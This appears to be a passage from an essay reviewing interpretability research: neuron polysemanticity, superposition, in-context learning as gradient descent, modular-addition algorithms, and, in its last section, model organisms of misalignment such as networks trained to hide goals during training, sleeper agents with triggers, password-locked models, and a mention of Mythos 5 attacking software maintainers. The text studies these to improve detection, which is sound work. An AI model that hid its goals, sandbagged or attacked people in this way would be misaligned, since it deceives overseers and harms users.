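Later tests required more than a plausible description. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to the essay, studied a different language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped each neuron's firings by the computation they took part in, and found that most neurons had one group, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what the neurons did. Using these descriptions, a judge could distinguish passages where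 a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the agents used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It is hard to see how they could have done this if the descriptions merely rationalised a jumble of unrelated firings. Tigges and colleagues still found that some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

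### What a neuron adds

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied what a neuron contributes when it fires, whereas earlier research had mostly examined which inputs make it fire. In a language model, each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap used a method called the J-lens to interpret these vectors, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

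They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Even a neuron that looks mixed may contribute only one. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name.

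This bears on the version of the toy model that has neurons. Suppose one neuron fired for both "cat" and "car". Its output vector is fixed, so it would push towards both concepts whenever it fired for either, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. If such neurons were common, Shone and Dunlap should have seen pairs of unrelated concepts far more often than they did, unless the J-lens is bad at detecting them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also reports that adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered behaviour about as well as trained methods do, which shows that the vectors affect what the network does.

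None of this makes a language model easy to understand. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the network they tested increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open language models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear description, somebody would still have to work out how they combine, and more than one explanation may fit. The inneratom-ai group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

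### More concepts than dimensions

The 2026 findings mostly concern whether single neurons mix concepts. They provide much less evidence about superposition, which is when a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, and some of them suggest that networks do this. Many people nevertheless read the findings as a refutation of superposition.

Cammarata chose to count poles. In the worked example, the two concepts shared a single dimension, one stored as a positive number and the other as a negative number. If that dimension were a neuron, Cammarata's count would record two clean poles, each representing one concept. A layer whose poles were all perfectly clean could therefore hold twice as many concepts as it had neurons.

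The residual stream provides a stronger reason. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 neurons, which all write to a stream of only 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 output vectors for each dimension, so they can't all be at right angles. Shone and Dunlap found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which weakens the objection that each layer uses the stream for a different code. If most neurons add something clear and distinct, the stream must hold far more than 4,096 concepts.

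Counting vectors doesn't prove that a network uses superposition, because many neurons may add the same thing, such as "John". Some concepts may also be combinations of others. If the direction for "queen" is the sum of the directions for "royal" and "female", the network has three concepts in two dimensions without the interference that the toy model describes. Elhage and colleagues conceded that they had no satisfactory definition of a concept in this sense, and without one it is difficult to say how many a network contains. Superposition, as Shi and colleagues define it, also requires that a reader can recover each concept despite the overlap, and counting vectors doesn't show that this is possible.

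The toy model therefore showed that training can lead a network to overlap its concepts, which it was reasonable to doubt before 2022. It also explains why those small networks did so, because changing the rarity of the concepts or removing the ReLU changed the result. It has done badly as an explanation of the mixed neurons in InceptionV1, because changes in architecture removed the mixing without giving the network more room, and the cat and car neuron may never have been mixed. There is now less mixing left to explain in language models, and accident or the ambiguity of words could account for some of what remains.

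For the residual stream, superposition is still a good how-possibly explanation of how so many neurons can share so few dimensions. If a real network stores concepts as the toy model does, it should make particular mistakes when two concepts with overlapping directions are both present, and almost none otherwise. These mistakes would hardly ever show up in ordinary text, since two concepts that each appear independently in 5% of inputs appear together in only one input in 400, and real concepts are often much rarer. But researchers could choose pairs of concepts whose directions overlap, write passages that contain both, and compare the errors with those on passages that combine concepts whose directions are at right angles.

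## Whether the algorithm a network could run is the one it does run

Researchers who know what the parts of a network represent still have to work out what the network does with them. They often start by guessing an algorithm that would give the network's answers, then prove that a network of that design could run it and check that the answers match. But matching answers are weak evidence that the network runs that algorithm, because different algorithms can give the same answers. Selection sort and merge sort, for example, turn any list of numbers into the same sorted list.

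Researchers have argued about this mostly in the case of in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. If the prompt lists some English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually supply the French. Its weights don't change as it does this, so it is unclear how it learns. One proposal is that it uses the examples to run a version of gradient descent, the method of small, repeated corrections that developers use to train networks.

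### One step by hand

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that this is possible for simple problems. They studied transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer has attention layers, which combine information from different places in the prompt.

Suppose a prompt gives two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and asks for y when x = 3. Someone using gradient descent might guess that y = wx, start with w = 0, and measure the error over the N examples as

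L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

One step changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ,

where η sets the size of the step. If η is 0.2, then Δw = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The new guess is y = x, which predicts 3. The right answer is 6, but the error on the examples has fallen from 5 to 1.25.

An attention layer can get the same prediction without calculating w. It computes two numbers for each example, called a key and a value, and one for the question, called a query. It multiplies each value by its key and by the query, then adds up the results. In the team's construction, the key is the example's x, the query is the question's x, and the value is the error of the starting guess, which is −2 for the first example and −4 for the second. Scaling the total by η/N gives

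0.1 × [(−2 × 1 × 3) + (−4 × 2 × 3)] = −3,

and reversing the sign gives 3.

The same arithmetic can also be described as what statisticians call kernel smoothing. The layer predicts a weighted sum of the examples' answers, 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 4, with more weight on examples whose x gives a larger product with the question's x. The two descriptions always agree for this one layer, so no experiment could distinguish them. They can differ when several layers each improve on the previous layer's result.

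### What small transformers learned

The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald's team trained a single attention layer on random problems, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. On 10,000 new problems, the layer's predictions almost perfectly matched those of one step of gradient descent.

The team recognised that the algorithms could still differ, so they ran three more tests. They averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones, after correcting for scale, and the mixture performed just as well. They applied the trained layer repeatedly, and its error fell just as it does with repeated gradient descent, once they had reduced the step size of both. They also gave it inputs from a wider range than in training, and it got worse in the same way as gradient descent did. This last result is especially good evidence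 because few competent methods will make the same mistakes on hard problems, even though all of them will get the easy ones right.

The match was weaker for more realistic networks. The team had left out softmax, the step in standard attention that turns scores into positive weights adding up to one, and a single layer with softmax could not match gradient descent. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent. The team could reproduce their behaviour with a modified version of gradient descent, but for a five-layer network this meant tuning ten extra numbers, and each adjustable number makes a match easier to get and so less informative.

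Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that deeper transformers run something closer to iterative Newton's method. In the example above, gradient descent halves the remaining error in w at each step, whereas Newton's method squares it as a fraction of the right answer. If both methods start from a first guess of 1, their estimates of w, which should be 2, are:

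| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Third | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Fourth | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| Fifth | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

No one could tell the methods apart from the first two estimates alone, so Fu and colleagues compared predictions layer by layer. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three steps of Newton's method, and some made as much progress as hundreds of steps of gradient descent. This rules out plain gradient descent at one step per layer, but it doesn't prove that the network runs Newton's method. The team had to train a separate readout to get a prediction from each layer, and they note that other researchers later found a variant of gradient descent that imitates Newton's method.

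### From regression to language

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that these results concern transformers trained only on regression problems. Even if some set of weights can carry out gradient descent, a language model trained on ordinary text may not have such weights. In a network the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, von Oswald's construction would require more than 99.99% of the numbers in some weight matrices to be zero. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices have far fewer numbers near zero.

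Shen and colleagues also compared the language model's behaviour with that of gradient descent. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, because it adds up their errors. When the team reordered eight examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt, its answers changed considerably, and by more than the answers from versions of gradient descent that take examples one at a time. The team then trained copies of the model on the examples and compared their ten most likely next words with those the original gave when the examples were in its prompt. These lists overlapped less than the original's own lists did when the examples were reordered.

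This is strong evidence against exact equivalence between in-context learning and ordinary gradient descent on the network's weights. It is weaker evidence against von Oswald's hypothesis that gradient descent acts on a small model the network represents internally. Nobody knew where in LLaMA-7B to look for such a model, so the team tried a couple of plausible places. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

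Later work has produced more equivalences without settling the question. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that adding context, such as examples, to a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer's output as a certain change to its weights. Suppose an attention layer outputs 2 without the examples and 3 with them, and the next layer multiplies this by 4. The result with the examples is 12, which the network would also give without them if the 4 were a 6. A suitable number exists whenever the attention layer's output without the examples isn't zero, so this equivalence doesn't show whether the network is learning anything. Dherin and colleagues say that the hardware never performs the weight change, and that any series of changes to the weights can be written as gradient descent on some measure of error. Their regression experiment is more informative,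 because the implied changes pointed in much the same direction as those from actual training.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, similarly proved that attention can imitate a reinforcement learning algorithm, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. But *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning behaves like both gradient descent and a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answers of the most similar examples. Even for simple regression, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) found small transformers that relied mainly on layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's numbers, together with another mechanism that the paper did not identify. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) concludes that the theory is unsettled even for the kinds of problem where in-context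 learning reportedly works.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers have had more success with modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which eight o'clock plus six hours is two o'clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to do this with the numbers 0 to 112, and worked out its method from its weights and activations. The network placed the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face, and used trigonometric identities such as

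cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

to turn from the first number through the angle of the second. It used a handful of circles, on which the numbers came in different orders. Removing one of these from the calculation made the predictions worse, while removing other patterns did not.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found another method in networks that added just as accurately and also placed numbers around circles. They called Nanda's method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza uses the midpoint between the two numbers being added. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, or two o'clock. The midpoint of 11 and 3 lies towards 1, and doubling 1 also gives 2. Because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, both midpoints lie on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza.

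This method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The further apart the numbers are on the face, the closer their midpoint is to the centre. With p numbers in total, a Pizza network's score for the answer c to a + b, using one circle, is proportional to

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where k depends on how the numbers are arranged on the circle. The Clock's score has only the second factor. On the clock face, the first factor is 0.87 for 8 and 6, 0.5 for 11 and 3, and zero for 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre itself. A Pizza network can still add such numbers by using other circles, on which they are not opposite each other.

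The two methods therefore give the same answers but should produce different patterns of confidence, and Zhong's team found both patterns. They also looked at how slightly changing the network's representation of either number affects its output. A Pizza network uses only the sum of the two representations, so the same small change to either has the same effect, whereas in a Clock network the effects generally differ. When the team forced attention to treat the two numbers equally, training tended to produce Pizza networks. Some networks ran several imperfect methods side by side.

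In 2025 Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja, Gavin McCracken and colleagues disputed the distinction. They analysed whole groups of neurons across hundreds of trained networks and concluded that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm, using representations with the same overall shape. The disagreement is partly about how much two calculations can differ and still count as one algorithm. There is reason to keep the distinction when predicting when a network will be unsure of its answer, but it may not be needed to explain how such networks add in general.

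### Many explanations of one small network

Problems can arise even when we know every number in a single network. Suppose a network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Two of its hidden neurons have activations h₁ and h₂, and its output is (h₁ + h₂ − 1)/2.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
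| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone might count a neuron as "on" if its activation is at least 1. The first neuron then detects "A or B", the second detects "not both", and the output is 1 when both are on. Someone else might count a neuron as on only if its activation is 2. The first neuron then detects "A without B", the second detects "B without A", and the output is 1 when either is on. These are different algorithms, and both fit every row.

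Swapping activations can test the two readings. Suppose the network receives A = 1 and B = 1, but h₁ is replaced with its value for A = 1 and B = 0, which is 2. On the first reading, the output should stay at 0, because "A or B" was already true and "not both" is still false. On the second, the output should be 1, because "A without B" has become true. The actual output is (2 + 0 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Both readings misdescribe the network, because it adds amounts instead of combining yes-or-no answers.

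Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, and counted the explanations that passed the usual tests. They found 85 circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections, that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. On average, there were 535.8 consistent ways to read the neurons in a circuit as logical steps, which makes about 45,500 explanations in all. They also took two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry out each formula's steps. Even when they tested by swapping activations, 159 placements of steps on neurons passed perfectly, including some for each formula.

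Larger networks had more explanations. As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, possibly because fewer neurons were available for each task. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 perfect circuits.

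Some of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. In one example, two of the successful formulas used the same two neurons and differed only in whether one neuron was labelled as detecting "both" or "not both". Others placed "A or B" in different neurons, which would matter to anyone who wanted to switch that step off. The circuit test also has a more basic limitation, which is that a circuit that computes XOR on its own shows what part of the network could do, but the whole network may get its answer mainly from other parts.

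More data doesn't always solve the problem either. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested a common way of comparing vision networks with human perception. Researchers adjust each network's representations to fit people's judgements, such as which of three pictures is the odd one out, and treat the network that predicts best as the most human-like. Avitan and Golan used each of 20 networks in turn to simulate the judgements, then fitted all 20 networks to them. The method identified the true source much more often than the 5% expected from guessing, but its success rate levelled off below 80% even with millions of judgements.

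The errors were systematic: some networks tended to score best on data that others had generated. Avitan and Golan attribute this mainly to the fitting, which can change a network's representations enough to hide how it differs from the others. Their test always included the true source among the candidates, which made it easier in one respect than the real problem, since nobody thinks that any of the 20 networks is a human visual system.

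### What a mechanistic explanation has to match

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a standard that an explanation can't meet just by matching a network's outputs. They say a mechanistic explanation should be about the network itself, refer to things that are really there, trace the causal steps from input to output, and be open to refutation by evidence. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. This resembles Craver's demand that the parts of a model correspond to parts of the mechanism.

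By this standard, Dherin's weight change doesn't explain how a language model answers, because the changed weights don't exist anywhere in the network. The Clock is a much better explanation, because researchers can find its circles in the activations and remove them.

One reply to the XOR results is that a network can have several true explanations at different levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels from the vision scientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how the hardware runs it. "It adds the numbers", "it uses the Clock algorithm" and a list of every multiplication could all be true of one network. Two descriptions can also be equivalent at the same level, as gradient descent and kernel smoothing are for von Oswald's single layer.

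This is a good reply when the explanations agree about what the network would do. It doesn't help with the two readings of the XOR neurons, which are at the same level and make different predictions about the swap. Méloux and colleagues deliberately counted explanations that shared a level and a purpose. They also consider the pragmatic reply that it doesn't matter which explanation is true if each lets people predict and control the network. But explanations that are equally useful for familiar inputs may not be equally useful for new ones, which are often the reason people wanted an explanation.

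### Tests that tell algorithms apart

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing part of a network or replacing its activation with something uninformative. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated induction heads, which are parts of attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. Without these heads, two small language models predicted made-up sequences no better than chance. Because removing almost any part of a network might damage it, the paper also tested removing the same number of other heads at random, which did little harm.

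Ablation can still identify the wrong part as responsible. Earlier studies had found that removing induction heads made language models worse at learning from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, in 12 language models. Heads that scored highly as one type tended to score fairly highly as the other. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion weights performed about as well as they did after losing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads still seriously reduced performance.

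The result depends on the measure and the network. Induction heads mattered more when in-context learning was measured in another common way, by how much better a language model predicts the 500th word than the 50th. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also found that function-vector heads mattered more for learning from examples. In that study, however, language models that gained layers during training, or used the same layers repeatedly, relied more on induction heads than ordinary ones did.

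Ablation shows only that a network needs a part, while swapping activations can show something about what the part does. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave the language models examples with shuffled answers, such as English words paired with the wrong French ones. They then replaced one head's activation with its average from correctly paired examples, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. A large increase meant that the head was carrying information about the task. The test doesn't show how the network worked out the task from the examples, which is what the gradient descent hypothesis is meant to explain.

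Predictions about unfamiliar inputs can test that hypothesis more directly. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on regression and then changed the range of the answers. Gradient descent handled the change much better than the transformer did. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) found that transformers failed on shifted problems that standard statistical methods solve exactly. These failures suggest that the networks had learned something specific to their training data rather than a general algorithm.

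But a network that fails on new inputs may still be running gradient descent, which itself fails when inputs are so large that each step overshoots. Von Oswald's single layer failed in this way. Researchers therefore have to compare a network's errors with those of a particular algorithm with particular settings. For language models, this would require a more specific hypothesis about where the network represents the quantity it is adjusting and how large its steps are.

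## Whether a network trained to misbehave can stand for one that was not

An explanation of a network is hard to check when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers sometimes get round this by training the answer in themselves. For example, they train a language model to believe false facts about baking cakes, or to keep a secret word, and then test whether their tools can find what they put there. Such a network is called a model organism, a term from biology, where researchers study mice and fruit flies to learn about other species. AI researchers also build model organisms that deceive people or misbehave in other ways. Nobody doubts that these networks have the behaviour, but there is dispute over what we can learn from them about networks that nobody trained to behave that way.

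### Why researchers build networks that misbehave

Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, were worried mainly about AI systems that deceive the people training them. For example, a system might behave well during training so that its developers would deploy it, and then pursue a different objective. At the time there was almost no strong evidence that this happened, and researchers were choosing what to work on largely by philosophical argument. Waiting for natural cases might not have helped, since a system that was good at deception would escape notice. Hubinger's team proposed that researchers start with networks they know are deceptive because they trained them to be.

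In one design, the prompt tells a language model to say that it hates the user, while training rewards it for being helpful and harmless. A label shows whether each conversation comes from training or real use, and the network can reason in a private space that the reward ignores. After training, the researchers switch the label to real use and see whether the network returns to the hostile goal. If it does, they repeat the experiment but give the network less help, for instance by making it work out for itself whether it is still in training.

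The team hoped to judge how far away a failure is by how much help the network needs. They described four degrees of realism:

- The network can misbehave if researchers explicitly train or prompt it to.
- It misbehaves after training that makes this unusually likely, perhaps because a way of cheating is easy to find.
- It misbehaves after training much like the kind developers normally use.
- It misbehaves even after training that developers designed to prevent it.

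They called results of the first kind "merely existence proofs". Results of the last kind would be evidence of how likely misbehaviour is when developers try to avoid it.

A single organism of the first kind is enough to show that a network can hide a goal throughout training. Hubinger's team also wanted to learn what causes deception and which methods prevent it, and organisms used to study those questions must resemble natural cases in whatever affects the answer. The team's political aim requires the same resemblance. They hoped for a scientific consensus like the one on ozone damage that made the Montreal Protocol possible, and for that scientists would have to agree that the danger is real and hard to remove, not just that it is possible.

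They argued that the project would be informative however it went. If misaligned organisms proved hard to build, alignment would be easier than expected, and if they proved easy to build, misalignment would be more common than expected. But the ease of training a network to misbehave is weak evidence of how often networks learn to misbehave without that training.

Hubinger's team themselves raised a similar objection, that misalignment in a model organism may have different causes from misalignment in practice, so a remedy for one might not work on the other. They called this a real risk and suggested building organisms in many different ways and looking for results that hold across all of them.

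### From mice to people and from network to network

Biologists have had much longer to think about this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes several views of what justifies an inference from one species to another. Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie regard laboratory animals as specimens, and think that conclusions about other species rest on shared ancestry and on evidence that evolution has preserved the relevant mechanisms. Lorenzo Sartori argues that general background assumptions about a species are not enough to show that a particular claim is accurate, so researchers have to justify each claim separately. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, in *Representing with model organisms*, add that only selected parts of the animal represent anything, so a mouse might represent only how human cells repair their DNA.

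Biologists can support an inference from mice to people with shared descent, knowledge of mechanisms, and tests in people. AI researchers have a little of each kind of support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about using neural networks in place of animals, partly because the two share no evolutionary history. That objection is weaker when one network stands for another. A network trained to misbehave and a popular chatbot may have started as the same network, or as similar networks trained on similar text, which is a good reason to expect them to process language in similar ways.

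However, researchers added the misbehaviour afterwards, so it isn't part of what the two networks share. The network trained to misbehave is like a mouse that has liver disease because researchers deleted one of its genes. The mouse's liver shares an origin with ours, but its disease may not have the same cause as a patient's.

Researchers also know much less about mechanisms in networks than biologists know about mechanisms in mice, as the disputes over in-context learning show. Drug companies can follow a study in mice with a trial in patients, but if the worry is deception that nobody can detect, researchers don't know which systems to test. But unlike biologists, who can't rerun the evolution of the mouse, they can repeat a network's training with a single change.

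Laboratories breed mice to be very similar, which makes results easier to reproduce, but biologists have found that this can also make the mice less representative. Some researchers now expose their mice to microbes again to make them better models of human disease.

### The worst case and the realistic case

Researchers build some model organisms to be as difficult as possible rather than typical, much as engineers test a bridge with more weight than traffic will ever put on it. A password-locked network, for example, shows a certain ability only when the prompt contains a password. Suppose a method draws out that ability without the password. If the ability is at least as well hidden as any in a natural network, the method should work on natural networks too, even if their abilities are hidden for quite different reasons.

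This kind of test requires less resemblance than one using a realistic organism, but "at least as well" is still a claim about natural networks. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* gives reasons to doubt it for some existing organisms. Simple detectors that read a network's activations can catch "sleeper agents", which misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Training that doesn't target the misbehaviour can make smaller sleeper agents forget the trigger. A password-locked network can recover its full ability after memorising some weak answers.

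These results might mean that real scheming would be easy to remove, or that the organisms are shallow in a way that real schemers would not be. In 2023 Hubinger's team wrote that if training removed the deception from every such organism, this would be evidence that the same kind of deception was unlikely to arise in practice. They didn't expect that result, and it would be weak evidence if the organisms are shallow.

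In a realistic model organism, meaning a network deliberately trained to misbehave, the hidden behaviour has to be as hard to find as it is in natural cases. If a tool finds the behaviour in 70% of organisms, people would like to conclude that it would find it in about 70% of natural cases. For that conclusion to hold, the organisms must match natural networks in everything that affects the tool.

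### Traces of the training

Researchers make most model organisms by narrow finetuning, which means further training a finished language model on a small range of text. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, warned that this may make the new material unnaturally prominent. Slocum had implanted false facts in networks to test methods of finding hidden behaviour, but the networks brought up the facts in only loosely related conversations, which made the test too easy.

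Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured the problem in 33 organisms made from seven networks. Twenty of the organisms had learned false facts. Six had learned to hide a word in a guessing game, six had trained on bad advice, and one had learned to love cats. The team gave each organism and its original network the same 10,000 passages of unrelated text, recorded the activations in a middle layer over the first five tokens, and took the average difference at each position:

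δ = average of (h_organism − h_original).

They then translated δ into words. Depending on the type of organism and the network, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to what the organism had learned, even though the passages were unrelated to it. They also added δ to the activations as the organism wrote. When they did this to the cat-loving network and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

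To find out how much the trace revealed, the team had an AI agent guess what each organism had learned. The agent got the general idea for 91% of the organisms when it had the trace and five chances to question the networks, and for 82% when it had the trace but could ask no questions. Without the trace, it got the general idea for only 39%, even with 50 chances to question the networks.

Minder's team suspected overfitting, meaning that the networks had adapted too closely to their training text. If every training document is about cakes, a network can improve its predictions by always favouring words about cakes. Suppose "cake" is one word in 10,000 in ordinary text but one in 100 in those documents, and the network raises the word's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 everywhere. If we measure error as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, the average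 error falls by about 0.036 per word on the cake documents and rises by about 0.009 on ordinary text. Narrow finetuning includes no ordinary text, so it does not penalise that rise.

To test this, the team replaced the part of the organism's activations that lay along δ with the original network's values. This worsened predictions of the finetuning text in all three networks. It improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them, as overfitting would imply, but the result for the third was unclear. The training that turns a network into a chatbot, which uses much more varied text, left little or no readable trace.

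### Seven ways to teach the same quirk

A trace might be easy to read only because the organism shows its behaviour very strongly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 organisms from two small networks and gave each organism one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military.

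They taught each quirk in seven ways. Six used example conversations, documents such as news articles, or pairs of answers in which one was preferred, each with and without unrelated material mixed in. For the seventh, they took OLMo, a network whose developers had published all their data, adapted some of its original preference data to include the quirk, and repeated that stage of its post-training. This comes closest to how a network might pick up a quirk naturally.

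The team adjusted the training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, with nearly all of them within six percentage points of the integrated version. The results of four interpretability tools still differed greatly between recipes. The integrated organisms were usually among the hardest to interpret, but which recipe was easiest often depended on the quirk or network. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference in the organisms tested, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the differences between recipes.

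Szablewski's team also trained 96 "students" on the answers of organisms made from a different network. One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another network's activations. It identified the quirk much less often in the students:

| How the network got its quirk | Average success of the activation oracle |
| --- | --- |
| Any of the seven recipes | 41.1% |
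| The integrated recipe only | 10.8% |
| From a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| From a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| From a teacher trained on preferences | 5.6% |

An organism's behaviour therefore doesn't determine how easily a tool can explain it. A developer who tested the oracle only on organisms made from conversations or documents could have been far too confident in it. But the study used networks with about a billion weights and harmless quirks, so it doesn't show how well these tools would find deception in a large system.

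### Whether an organism is still like an ordinary network

Training a network to misbehave can also damage it in ways that hide the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for a good model organism. It should show the behaviour reliably, and only under the right conditions. It should keep the original network's general abilities. Its reasoning and activations should look natural, meaning that they are hard to tell apart from the original's and don't give the behaviour away.

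Many existing organisms do badly on the last two. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 organisms from another project, each of which used a hidden rule to make decisions such as whether to buy a car. The organisms had been trained on one-word answers, and one of them gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. On average, they scored 86% of the original network's result on a test of conversation and 47% on the naturalness of their reasoning. When Wang's team retrained them on preference pairs, both scores improved. The more an organism's general abilities improved, the better one tool became at recovering its rule.

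The same tool did better on Szablewski's organisms when they had kept more of their original abilities. Unrealistic training can therefore mislead researchers about how hard a behaviour is to find. It can leave a trace that makes the behaviour easier to find, or damage the network's abilities in a way that makes it harder.

Wang and colleagues then trained organisms with a more realistic fault, bias in answering medical questions. Some favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others chose low doses for Asian patients. Preference training preserved medical knowledge better than training on the biased answers directly. The team got the best results by also moving each weight part of the way back to its original value:

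W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_trained.

For example, if training had changed a weight from 2 to 3, a q of 0.8 would make it 2.8. In one organism with the age bias, the bias was as frequent at a q of 0.8 as it had been before any adjustment. As the team moved the weights back toward their original values, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original network's, but at a q of 0.6 or less the bias became too rare for the team's purposes.

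When an AI agent investigated 163 of these organisms, scores on the criteria were related to how much the tools revealed, but the direction of the relationship varied. The tools revealed more about the racial bias in organisms with higher medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in organisms that were better at conversation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these are only correlations, and that researchers could train organisms to score well without making them more realistic.

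The criteria are also limited because they compare an organism with the network it came from, not with one that acquired the same bias naturally. A medical language model might learn a bias from thousands of old case reports, along with the assumptions behind those reports. An organism could meet all three criteria and still lack those assumptions, because its creators taught it only which answers to choose.

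### What survives an unnatural origin

Suppose a tool identifies the hidden behaviour in 90 of 100 organisms, but in only 20 after researchers remove the trace of their training. Most of its success depended on the trace, which, in Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda's terms, is a part of the organism that represents nothing in the target. If natural cases have no such trace, 20% is a better estimate than 90% of the tool's success rate on them, although it could still be wrong for other reasons.

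The model organisms still show that the behaviour is possible, however they acquired it, and one that still responds to its trigger after safety training shows that such training can fail. A detection tool's failures on these organisms may carry over to networks that weren't trained to misbehave better than its successes do, since a tool that misses a behaviour when training has left a trace is unlikely to do better without one. But this holds only if the training made the behaviour easier to find, and Wang's results show that training can make it harder.

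A network trained to misbehave is least useful for explaining why another system behaved as it did. If researchers trained a network to attack software maintainers, it would behave as Mythos 5 did, but they would have caused the behaviour themselves. They might learn from it how to detect or stop such attacks, but not why Mythos 5 made one.

Cloud and Slocum defend narrow finetuning on several grounds. A good theory of an effect can justify applying it to other kinds of training. Some companies let customers finetune language models on narrow data, so the experiments directly study a kind of training that is used in practice. Real schemers might also think about their schemes all the time, and a model organism with an obvious trace would then resemble them. That possibility is a good reason to keep some such model organisms, but not to treat them as typical.

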